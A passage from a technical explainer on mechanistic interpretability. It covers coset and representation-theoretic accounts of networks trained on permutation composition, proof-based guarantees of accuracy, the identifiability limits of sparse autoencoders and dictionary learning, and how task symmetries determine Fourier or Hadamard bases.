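C = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) ÷ (variance of f over the whole group)

A list that is constant on every coset scores 0. The subgroup of 20 has six cosets, so an unrelated list would score almost 6. The neuron in the histogram scored 2.96 after 100,000 steps of training and less than 0.00001 after 130,000. The group of permutations of five objects has only 156 subgroups, so the researchers could try them all on every neuron and keep the best match. The search must exclude the subgroup containing only the do-nothing permutation, because its cosets are single permutations and every list would score 0. Across these networks and 100 others trained on six objects, over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below 0.000001.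 Deleting the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

Power and colleagues had already found cosets using t-SNE, an unsupervised method that places similar vectors close together on a page. They applied it to a network's output weights and recognised the resulting clusters as cosets. Chughtai and colleagues also found coset clusters when they applied t-SNE to the input weights, though for a different subgroup. They wrote that it was hard to say whether this meant anything, because t-SNE is partly random. Both groups identified the cosets without having looked for them, but neither recognised them as part of the mechanism.

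The sign neurons are the simplest example of how the mechanism works. In one of them, l(a) is the sign of a, and r(b) is minus the sign of b:

| a | b | l(a) + r(b) | After ReLU | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| odd | odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | odd |

Stander and colleagues swap the last two cases in their main text, but their figure caption has them in the right order. The product is odd if the neuron is active, but could be odd or even if it is inactive. A second neuron with both signs reversed is active only in the last row, so both neurons are inactive exactly when the product is even. Subtracting the sum of their activations from 1 gives 1 for even products and −1 for odd ones, which is the sign of a times the sign of b. The matrices of the sign representation are single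 numbers, so here multiplying matrices and testing for a coset are the same computation.

Most neurons use larger sets of cosets. For example, one neuron might test whether ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Permutation b moves that object to some place k, and permutation a moves the object in some place m to place 1, so ab moves the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when k = m. The place k depends only on which left coset b is in, and m depends only on which right coset a is in. In an example from Stander and colleagues, places 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The list l contains the value for m, and r contains minus the value for k. If k and m are both 2, the neuron receives 2 − 2 = 0. If m is 1 and k is 4, it receives 4 + 2 = 6. Some mismatches give a negative sum, which ReLU turns into 0, the same output as for a match, so the network needs a second neuron with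 the signs reversed.

When either neuron is active, the output weights lower the scores of all answers that send place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and their results together identify the permutation.

### Interventions that a different network also passed

Stander and colleagues argued that observations alone cannot confirm a mechanism, so they altered the networks to test four predictions of the coset explanation, all of which came true. Left and right cosets differ, so exchanging the lists for a and b should ruin the answers. Reversing the sign of one list should stop the sums from cancelling, but reversing both should do no harm. An absolute value should work better than ReLU, because it does not discard the negative sums.

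In the third study, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then made the same changes to 128 networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the one-element subgroup, so the networks cannot be using exact cosets. At most, they could be using the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues describe.

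| Change | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the lists for a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one list | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both lists | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The results went in the same direction in both groups. ReLU(x) is x/2 plus |x|/2, so if the x/2 terms cancel out across the neurons, replacing ReLU with an absolute value doubles the useful part of the signal. That would lower the loss of any network that is already nearly always right. The absolute value test may therefore be less distinctive than it seemed when it cut the loss on permutations from about two millionths to less than one trillionth, the result that had made it look like the most distinctive test.

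The interventions were therefore weak evidence for cosets. Their results could have refuted the coset explanation and did not, but they were also consistent with other explanations. An intervention supports one mechanism over another only if its result would be unlikely under the other mechanism.

### How different are the two explanations?

Stander and colleagues believed that the matrix explanation was wrong. They found no lookup table of matrices in the weights and no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation. They also pointed out that the group has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so the two descriptions cannot match one to one. Neurons that tested for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.814. The average correlation was about zero between neurons that tested for cosets of closely related subgroups,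 although such neurons often share a representation.

They accepted that the scores correlate with traces, but explained the correlation by saying that the network counts the cosets that ab and c have in common. For the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. Each such object gives ab and c one coset in common, so the number of shared cosets is the trace plus 1. The 84.8% therefore fits both explanations equally well.

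The two explanations are even closer than this suggests. If each of the 25 tests gives a clean yes or no, the results form a 5 × 5 grid, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, that is the permutation matrix of ab. Removing the part that never changes leaves the standard representation, so it is unsurprising that Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the neurons' activations. They were right that the hidden layer contains these matrices, but a network can produce them without matrix multiplication, and the coset explanation gives a better idea of how.

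### Five vectors

The coset explanation does not fully determine the values or the output weights. Any five different values would give a sum of zero when k equals m, but some choices would make other sums so small that the network could barely distinguish them from zero. The explanation requires only that the output weights be lower for answers in the coset than for answers outside it, which is true of many sets of weights.

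Wu and colleagues found the missing structure in the five evenly spaced vectors that the standard representation permutes. In their account, every neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, and the values for the five places come from projecting the vectors onto a single line shared by all the neurons in the circuit. The same vectors also determine the output weights. For the neurons that test whether place 5 goes to place 1, the weight is −4/5 for answers that take 5 to 1 and +1/5 for all others, up to a scale factor.

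This is specific enough to calculate a score. Write v₁ to v₅ for the five values. Let w be the permutation that undoes b, then does c, then undoes a. If c is the right answer, w leaves everything in place. Adding up the 25 neurons gives

score(c) = constant − sum over places k of ReLU(v at place w(k) − v at place k)

With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the constant is 8. The right answer loses nothing and scores 8. If w swaps places 1 and 2, the answer loses 2 and scores 6. If w reverses all five places, the answer loses 12 and scores −4. For every wrong answer, w moves at least one place to a place with a higher value, so the answer loses something. The score depends only on w, so the right answer has the highest score by the same margin for every pair of inputs.

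They found this by combining hypotheses with automatic tools. They first confirmed that each neuron's lists fitted a single irreducible representation, using matrices from a computer algebra program. This let them replace each list of 120 numbers with a 4 × 4 matrix. They correctly guessed how a neuron's three matrices were related by analogy with an earlier account of modular addition. A standard decomposition then showed that each matrix was built from just two vectors, and the k-means algorithm sorted the vectors into tight clusters. Finally, they checked that the representation moves each cluster centre onto another one. The decomposition and clustering need no group theory, but only someone who knew representation theory would have constructed the matrices they were applied to.

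Wu and colleagues also proved that the two earlier observations are connected. If a list is constant on the cosets of some subgroup and belongs to a single irreducible representation, then it must come from projecting a set of vectors that the representation permutes. The earlier teams had together found everything about a single list in a single neuron, but they missed how the lists within a neuron, and the neurons within a circuit, relate to each other.

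The new account also explained why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had trained 50 networks from different random starting points and found that they learned the standard representation much more often than the standard representation multiplied by the sign, even though the two have matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors that the standard representation shuffles has five members, so a complete circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. For the other representation, the smallest set has ten members, so the circuit needs 100. Ranking all the representations by the size of this smallest set matches the order of how often networks learned them, but ranking them by matrix size does not.

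He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, that training drives each neuron in a simplified network to a single representation. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), however, researchers still find out which representations a network has learned only after training it.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

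All three explanations fitted many measurements, so Wu and colleagues wanted a test that would expose gaps in them. They took one from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. An explanation is valuable if it allows a shorter proof whose bound is still close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, which a good explanation improves.

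For permutations, the proof comes from a program that receives the network's weights and the explanation, and works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer beats every wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate from the weights how far the real network's scores could possibly be from the idealised ones.
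4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this possible error. The real network must be right on all of them.

A false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because its idealised network will be too far from the real one. For the five-vector account, the second step needs only one run of the idealised network, since the margin is the same for every pair. The whole calculation averaged 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and the speed advantage grows with the size of the group.

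Over 100 newly trained networks, the five-vector account gave an average guarantee of 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found many networks that did not fit the account. In some, the line onto which the vectors are projected varied from neuron to neuron. In others, some of the 25 pairs were missing. Leaving out both kinds raised the average to 91.7% on the remaining 55 networks. Because these exceptions were found by examining failed guarantees, the 91.7% measures how tight the proof is where the account holds. The 50.4% is a fairer measure of how well the account covers networks of this design.

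The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. This does not show that the explanation is false, because the program uses the worst case for anything an explanation leaves unspecified, and the coset explanation leaves most of the output weights unspecified. Its idealised networks had a positive margin, but the possible error was much larger. The explanation also doesn't cover the bias term, but the guarantee was still 0% for networks that Wu and colleagues trained without one. They had to translate the explanation into a proof themselves, and they concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. The neurons were constant on cosets in all 100 networks, including the networks that the five-vector account does not fit.

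A guarantee of 0% can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is incomplete, or that the proof is too loose. A high guarantee is much harder to get by accident, because the idealised network has to be close to the real one in every respect that affects the answers. By contrast, the success of the interventions was only weak evidence for the coset explanation, though failure would have been strong evidence against it.

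### What the mathematics made visible

All three teams knew the task and had the same textbooks available, but each measured something different. Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of each list lay in the space of a given representation. That measurement gives the same result for every list within the 16 dimensions of the standard representation, so it could not show that the network used only special ones. Stander and colleagues searched a catalogue of subgroups and found that the lists were constant on cosets, but their measure ignores which value each coset has. Wu and colleagues started with both results and asked which combinations of matrix entries the neurons used. All three teams had a good basis, but the mechanism was still in dispute a year after Chughtai and colleagues found the right 17 dimensions out of 120.

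Stander and colleagues list the advantages they had over anyone who studies a real model. Their networks were small, and they could run them on every possible input. The task had one correct answer for each input, and mathematicians had studied it in depth. They also had a ready-made basis for any function the neurons could compute on a permutation. They still found the project difficult and wrote that "the circuits we found surprised us".

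Some of these advantages disappear even within group theory. The search over subgroups was feasible because the group of permutations of five objects has only 156 of them. The group of permutations of twelve objects has 77 irreducible representations but more than ten billion subgroups, so the search that identified the coset neurons would be impractical even for researchers who knew exactly what they were looking for.

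## What can be recovered without a hypothesis, in theory

The teams that studied permutation networks had a catalogue of subgroups and representations to compare with the weights. Someone without a catalogue has only the network and some general assumptions about what an answer looks like. These are enough only if the answer is identifiable, meaning that it is the only one that fits both the evidence and the assumptions. If several answers fit equally well, a better algorithm will not help to choose between them.

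### Two sources and a rotation

Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each produce numbers that follow a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. A method sees many pairs of these numbers as points on a plane and has to find the two original axes. Rotating the axes by an angle θ gives new coordinates:

u = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ
v = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

The variances of u and v are both cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Their covariance is −sin θ cos θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, and for Gaussians like these, zero covariance means independence. So u and v are also two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1. The cloud of points is perfectly round, so no method can recover the original axes from it, however many points it has. There was a similar tie for PCA on the five-hour clock, but those points still formed pentagons that another method could have found.

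Now let each source be a coin flip, worth 1 or −1. The points are the corners of a square. After a rotation by 45 degrees, u is either 0 or ±1.41, and v is 0 exactly when u is not. The two are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. The average fourth power of u picks up the difference:

Gaussian sources: 3 at every angle
coin flips: 1 + sin²(2θ)

The second value is lowest when the axes line up with the sources, so a method can find the sources by minimising it. But this doesn't determine which source is which, or which side of a coin counts as positive. Independent component analysis builds on this idea. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, credit Comon (1994) with the general result for linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian sources.

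### When sparsity fixes the dictionary

Sparsity can also restore a unique answer. If only one of two sources is ever active at a time, the points lie on two lines, and the lines are the axes. Dictionary learning extends this to more directions than the space has dimensions. It assumes that each activation vector y equals Aa, where the columns of A are m directions and the list a has at most k nonzero entries. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that A and a are unique, apart from the order and scale of the directions, under three conditions:

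1. Two different lists with at most k nonzero entries never give the same y.
2. The samples cover the possible combinations of active directions well enough.
3. Any rival dictionary also has m directions and uses at most k at a time.

When k is 1, the proof is short and uses one sample along each of the m directions. A rival dictionary must represent each sample as a multiple of one of its own directions. Two samples can't share a rival direction, because they would then be parallel, which the first condition forbids. The m samples therefore correspond one-to-one with the m rival directions, so each rival direction is parallel to one of the originals.

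The pentagon of feature directions meets the first condition only if one feature is active at a time. If two can be active, the first and third at strength 1 add up to the same vector as the second at strength 0.618.

The second condition is hard to meet. With random samples, Hillar and Sommer's guarantee requires k + 1 samples for every possible set of k active directions. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 directions, 40 of them active at a time, on 512 million word fragments. For those sizes, the guarantee would require about 10⁹⁸ samples, so the theorem guarantees little about dictionaries of a realistic size. That many samples would be sufficient, but probably far more than necessary.

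Even when the answer is unique, it can be hard to find. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, treat the easier case of n directions in n dimensions. A number of samples proportional to n log n is then enough to determine the answer, and their algorithm finds it in reasonable time if the lists are sparse enough. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) allows more directions than dimensions, but its exact guarantee limits the number of active directions to the order of d^(1/5) and r^(1/6), for r directions in d dimensions. With 768 dimensions and 4,096 directions, both limits are about four, up to a constant factor. Nelson and colleagues' autoencoders used ten times as many active directions.

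Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that sparse autoencoders trained with a simplified method can recover the features. The proof assumes that each activation combines a small, fixed number of features with positive strengths, and that the feature directions are nearly at right angles. Features must also seldom occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In an experiment with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as this share approached 1/√256, or 1/16. Many concepts in ordinary text would break this limit, since a passage that mentions Paris often mentions France. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in a still narrower case, where features are so rare that almost no input contains two.

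Chen and colleagues also drop the assumption that the number of features is known. A correct dictionary may then split one true feature into several, so the answer is unique only after someone merges the pieces.

Nelson and colleagues use a weaker standard. They call a sparse autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same directions and activate the same ones on each input, whether or not these match anything real. They prove that two runs can learn exactly the same directions and still activate different ones on the same input. On a language model's activations, two standard autoencoders shared only about 40% of the directions that either one activated. A redesigned autoencoder raised this overlap to 99.7% on artificial data but did no better than the standard version on the language model.

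### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The coin-flip example assumed that the sources mix linearly. Without some restriction like this on the mixing, knowing that the sources are non-Gaussian no longer helps us recover them. Locatello and colleagues proved this for disentanglement, which tries to learn a representation in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's position or colour. For two or more independent factors z with a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere.

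One can build such a function from the Gaussian example. It takes two independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, stretches each into a Gaussian, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and squeezes both coordinates back to the range from 0 to 1. The new coordinates are again independent and evenly spread. But if the first factor moves from 0.5 to 0.84 while the second stays at 0.5, both new coordinates move from 0.5 to 0.76. Because the function is invertible, a process that starts from the new coordinates can undo it and then produce the same images, so someone who sees only the images cannot tell which set of factors produced them.

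The theorem therefore rules out any method that uses only samples and is guaranteed to separate the factors regardless of how the data were generated. A method can still succeed on data that fit its assumptions, as independent component analysis does on linear mixtures. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use further evidence, such as labels. Interpretability researchers have further evidence too, because they can tell from the weights which directions later layers read and where a ReLU acts on single neurons.

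Experiments in the same paper suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

### The geometry that each sparse autoencoder assumes

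Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, apply this lesson to sparse autoencoders. In the standard design, an entry is active when its weighted sum is positive, so the points where this happens all lie on one side of a flat boundary. An entry can therefore match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. If three concepts share a direction and differ only in strength, say 1, 2 and 3, no entry can respond to the middle one alone. Other designs choose their active entries differently and so assume something else:

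| Design | Which entries are active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those with a positive sum | Separable by a flat boundary |
| JumpReLU | Those with a sum above a learned threshold | Separable by a flat boundary |
| TopK | The k largest | Separable by angle, all with the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Those whose learned points are closest to the input | Separable by distance |

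Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored entries from 0 to 1, where 1 means that an entry is active on all of a cluster and nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster occupied, so no small k worked for all five.

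SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues designed to address both problems, scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test. They don't present it as the best design for every purpose, and they recommend choosing a design that fits the geometry of the concepts. That is reasonable when the geometry is known, but a researcher using the autoencoder to discover the geometry can only try several designs and compare the results.

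### A feature on a circle

All the guarantees for dictionaries assume that a feature is a single direction that varies in strength. Some features in language models lie on circles instead. Suppose a network represents the time of year as a point that moves slightly each day around a circle of radius 1. A sparse autoencoder might cover the circle with twelve directions, 30 degrees apart, and activate one at a time.

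If the point is at an angle δ from the nearest direction, the best approximation is cos δ times that direction, and the error is sin δ. For a point halfway between two neighboring directions, δ is 15 degrees and the error is 26% of the point's length. But the squared error averaged over the whole circle is only 2.3%, so by the usual measure the dictionary explains almost 98% of the variance. Its entries would also be easy to label, roughly one per month, but a reader could not tell from the twelve labels that the network has one circle.

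Activating two neighbouring directions at once removes the error, but a common sparsity penalty is still lower when there are more directions. This penalty is on the total strength of the active directions. To represent a point halfway between two directions 90 degrees apart, each needs a strength of 0.707, for a total of 1.414. If they are 30 degrees apart, each needs 0.518, for a total of 1.035. The position of the directions is also arbitrary if the points cover the circle evenly, because turning all twelve by 10 degrees gives an equally good dictionary.

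Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two ways to represent a curved feature. A few directions can span the space that contains it, or many can tile the feature itself, each covering one stretch. They found that sparse autoencoders tend to mix the two, using many redundant entries that are only partly specialised. They suggest this is one reason training runs disagree, since different tilings of the same curve can be equally valid.

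A dictionary that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their shape, so the circle is still there. On artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the original curves by grouping entries that tended to occur together or exclude each other. This requires a second method, which adds the assumption that a feature can be a group of entries.

A uniqueness theorem would not have prevented the problem. Hillar and Sommer's theorem implies that the five-hour clock has only one five-direction dictionary that uses one direction at a time, and that dictionary did not help explain addition.

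### Features that do not add up to the activations

Dictionary learning also assumes, less obviously, that the activations are the sum of the features. An example from an online debate among interpretability researchers shows how this assumption can fail even if every feature is a single direction that later layers can read.

Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal is a particular combination of attributes and has its own direction. Some parts of the model read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the furriness direction to work out whether a room is bad for people with allergies. The model uses all 1,050 features, 1,000 for animals and 50 for attributes.

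The animal features and the attribute features each sum to the full activation vector, so adding up all 1,050 gives twice that vector. A dictionary containing both sets could correct this by halving every feature's strength, but the strengths would then no longer match the values that the model's parts read. If the dictionary contains only the animals, the allergy computation has small connections to hundreds of entries, and if it contains only the attributes, every fact about elephants depends on 50 entries.

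One participant in the debate objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals just common bundles of them, since this model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. That is true of the space, but if part of the model stores facts under the elephant direction, a description without that direction will make that part look more complicated than it is. The example is hypothetical, and nobody in the debate measured how common such cases are. If they are common, it may be better to split the weights into simple computations first and then see which directions each one reads.

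### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Even if we found the right features, we would still need to work out how the network uses them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of one very small network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR (1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). They found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to read each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that agreed with the activations, and found an average of 536 per subnetwork, or more than 45,000 in total.

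They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that might implement each one. To test a match, they changed a step of the algorithm and the corresponding neurons together, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

XOR on two inputs has only four cases, which gives an explanation few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. They also report that preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one.

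Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if a researcher may first transform each layer's activations with any invertible function, however complicated. They proved that a perfect match then exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
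2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

If the activations determine the input, a complicated enough function can recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's output for it, and produce activations that lead the network to that output. The function then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

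In experiments, Sutter and colleagues got perfect matches even without the fifth condition. In their task, a language model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. Their nonlinear functions matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random weights.

Two of their other results show a way to catch such false matches. The match broke down when the test sentences used names that were absent from the data used to fit the function. When they allowed only linear functions, the quality of the match followed the model's real performance much more closely during training. Sutter and colleagues understand why this might lead someone to prefer linear functions, but say they cannot formally justify the preference. Even linear functions sometimes did better at the task than the model itself.

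### How much a weak assumption has to supply

These results rule out discovery with no assumptions, but the assumptions can be much weaker than a hypothesis about the task. Assuming that the sources are independent and not Gaussian was enough to find the axes of the coin flips, without assuming anything specific to coins. Sparsity is equally general, so researchers can train the same kind of sparse autoencoder on a language model or an image model. The Fourier basis for numbers modulo 113, by contrast, is useful only to someone who already suspects that the network treats its inputs as positions on a circle. Researchers can also check some weak assumptions without understanding the task. Nelson and colleagues measure from the trained autoencoder how close its directions are to meeting the condition in their theorem, and anyone can test a fitted function on names that were not used to fit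 it.

How much an assumption helps depends on what it leaves undecided. Assuming sparsity can determine a set of directions without revealing that they form a circle. In the XOR networks, preferring simple explanations still left many candidates. An assumption about symmetry would help connect the directions. If moving every date forward by a month leaves the form of a computation unchanged, that shift maps each of the twelve month directions to the next, which is a reason for a method that looks for such symmetries to treat them as one object.

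## Finding the basis from a task's statistics and symmetries

A symmetry of a task is a change to the input that either changes the answer in a regular way or leaves it unchanged. In clock arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to either of two numbers always adds 1 to their sum. A researcher who knows this symmetry can calculate a basis before looking at any weights, and it is the same basis that Nanda and colleagues used. How much this helps with an unfamiliar task depends on how the researcher learns of the symmetry.

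### Why shifting picks out the waves

List the values of a function on the five-hour clock as v(0), v(1), v(2), v(3), v(4), and let S be the 5 × 5 matrix that moves the list along by one place. An eigenvector of S is a list that S merely multiplies by some number ω:

v(y + 1) = ω × v(y)

If the list starts with 1, it must continue ω, ω², ω³, ω⁴. The next step leads back to the start, so ω⁵ = 1. One solution is 1, which gives the constant list. The other four are complex numbers, which one can picture as points on a plane. Multiplying by them rotates the plane by 72, 144, 216 or 288 degrees. With 72 degrees, the five entries go once round a circle, and their horizontal and vertical coordinates are the slow cosine and the slow sine. The solution for 288 degrees traces the same circle backwards, and the other two give the fast waves in the same way. The eigenvectors of the shift are therefore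 the Fourier basis, with a cosine and a sine combined in each list of complex numbers.

The five values of ω are all different, so each eigenvector is unique apart from an overall factor. The shift can therefore separate the two frequencies that PCA could not, because it rotates one by 72 degrees and the other by 144.

Shifts by two or more places have the same eigenvectors, because all the shifts commute: doing them in either order gives the same result. Suppose that A and B are matrices with AB = BA, and that v is an eigenvector of A with the factor λ. Then

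A(Bv) = B(Av) = λ(Bv)

so Bv is also an eigenvector of A with the factor λ. If only multiples of v have that factor, then Bv is a multiple of v, which makes v an eigenvector of B as well.

Sometimes it takes several matrices to pin down the basis. XOR on whole numbers works digit by digit in binary, so 3 XOR 1 (11 and 01) is 10, or 2. On the numbers 0 to 3, XOR with 1 swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. Doing this twice changes nothing, so the only possible factors are 1 and −1, and each has a whole plane of eigenvectors. XOR with 2 divides both planes:

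| List | Factor under XOR with 1 | Factor under XOR with 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | −1 | −1 |

No two lists have the same pair of factors, so the two swaps together determine the basis, which mathematicians call the Hadamard basis.

Operations that do not commute cannot all have the same eigenvectors. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement, the Fourier transform, which exists for every finite group but in general only breaks the operations into blocks, with one kind of block for each irreducible representation. For the 120 permutations of five objects, it divides the space of lists of 120 numbers into subspaces of 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36 dimensions. Symmetry determines these subspaces but not the axes inside those with more than one dimension. The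 rival explanations of permutation networks disagreed mainly about what happens inside one of the 16-dimensional subspaces, so this calculation would not have settled their disagreement.

### Calculating the basis from the training data

Earlier theories of how networks learn modular addition began by rewriting the weights in the Fourier basis. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that this assumes the connection between the task and the Fourier basis, and they derive the basis from the training data instead. In their network, each of 2,000 neurons adds one learned number for the first input and another for the second, then applies GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The score for each of the 113 answers is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs.

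The derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that all the weights start out very small. The activation function is then close to a straight-line term plus a squared term.
2. Work out how training changes the weights. To a good approximation, the data matter only through a few tables of frequencies, the probability signatures. One table records how often each answer z occurs with a given first input x. Another records, for each x, how often each combination of second input y and answer z occurs.
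3. Fill in the tables for modular addition. Knowing x alone leaves every answer equally likely, so the terms that depend on the first table cancel. In the second, z always equals y + x, so the table for each x is a shift matrix divided by 113.
4. Find the shared eigenvectors of these shifts, which are the Fourier waves, and rewrite the weights in that basis.

After the last step, the equations for different frequencies separate. For one neuron and one frequency, let û, v̂ and ŵ be complex numbers that give the strength and phase of that wave in the neuron's three lists of weights (one for each input and one for the output). The first of them changes at the rate

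C × ŵ × (conjugate of v̂) − λ × û

and the other two follow similar equations. C is a constant, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a steady pull on all weights towards zero. If the three waves have equal strength s and their phases match, the rate becomes Cs² − λs. The wave grows if s is above λ/C and dies out if it is below. Strong waves also grow disproportionately fast, so a neuron that survives usually ends up with a single frequency, the one that had the best random start.

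The calculation does not use the order of the numbers, although the stripes in Nanda and colleagues' plots depended on it. A researcher given 113 unlabelled symbols could still fill in the tables, as long as the inputs and answers used the same symbols. A standard eigenvector routine would then return the waves with their entries scrambled. Sorting the symbols by their angle in any one wave would arrange them in a circle, with a constant step between neighbouring numbers that might be larger than 1. This would require the table of right answers, but no theory of repeating functions and no trained network.

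Wang and colleagues found that the approximate updates pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones during training, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 or more (1 means the same direction). The derivation depends on the squared term in the activation function's expansion. Tanh has no squared term near zero, and networks that used it did poorly on unseen pairs, as the derivation implies. Networks with a plain square or with ReLU generalised well. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the expansion in the first step does not apply to it and its success needs a separate explanation.

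The most specific test used the complete addition table for only seven numbers. Wang and colleagues started a real network and the simplified equations from identical weights, with 50 neurons each. About half the neurons settled on a frequency, and the equations predicted the same frequency for 93% of these. Random guessing would have been right about a third of the time, because seven numbers allow only three frequencies. This is good evidence that the equations can predict which frequency a neuron settles on, though it covers only the neurons that settled, in a very small network.

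They then predicted the basis for XOR on the numbers 0 to 63. The tables are now swaps like the ones above, so the predicted basis consists of 64 Hadamard lists. In the trained network, some neurons' three lists of weights each concentrated on the same Hadamard list, and these were the neurons that grew. The evidence is a set of plots, with no figure for the overall share of neurons that match and no comparison with another basis, such as the ordinary Fourier basis for 64 numbers. Mathematicians already knew that the Hadamard basis suits XOR. The advance is that the same procedure gave the right basis for both tasks without anyone having to recognise either task.

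Besides shared eigenvectors, the procedure requires that no single input give information about the answer. Otherwise, the cancellation in the third step fails. In multiplication modulo 60, for example, an input of 30 leaves only 0 and 30 as possible answers. Wang and colleagues claim only that their approximation describes one phase of training.

### Why training uses this basis

A basis that suits a task is not necessarily the one a network learns. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues show that some networks get every modular sum right with weights spread over many frequencies, and they explain why training avoids such solutions. A network's margin is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score. Multiplying all the weights by 10 would enlarge the margin without improving the network,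 so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size. By an earlier theorem, if training includes a very weak penalty on the size of the weights, the best solutions approach the largest possible margin.

Morwani and colleagues calculated which networks have the largest margin when a neuron contributes

(u(a) + v(b))² × w(c)

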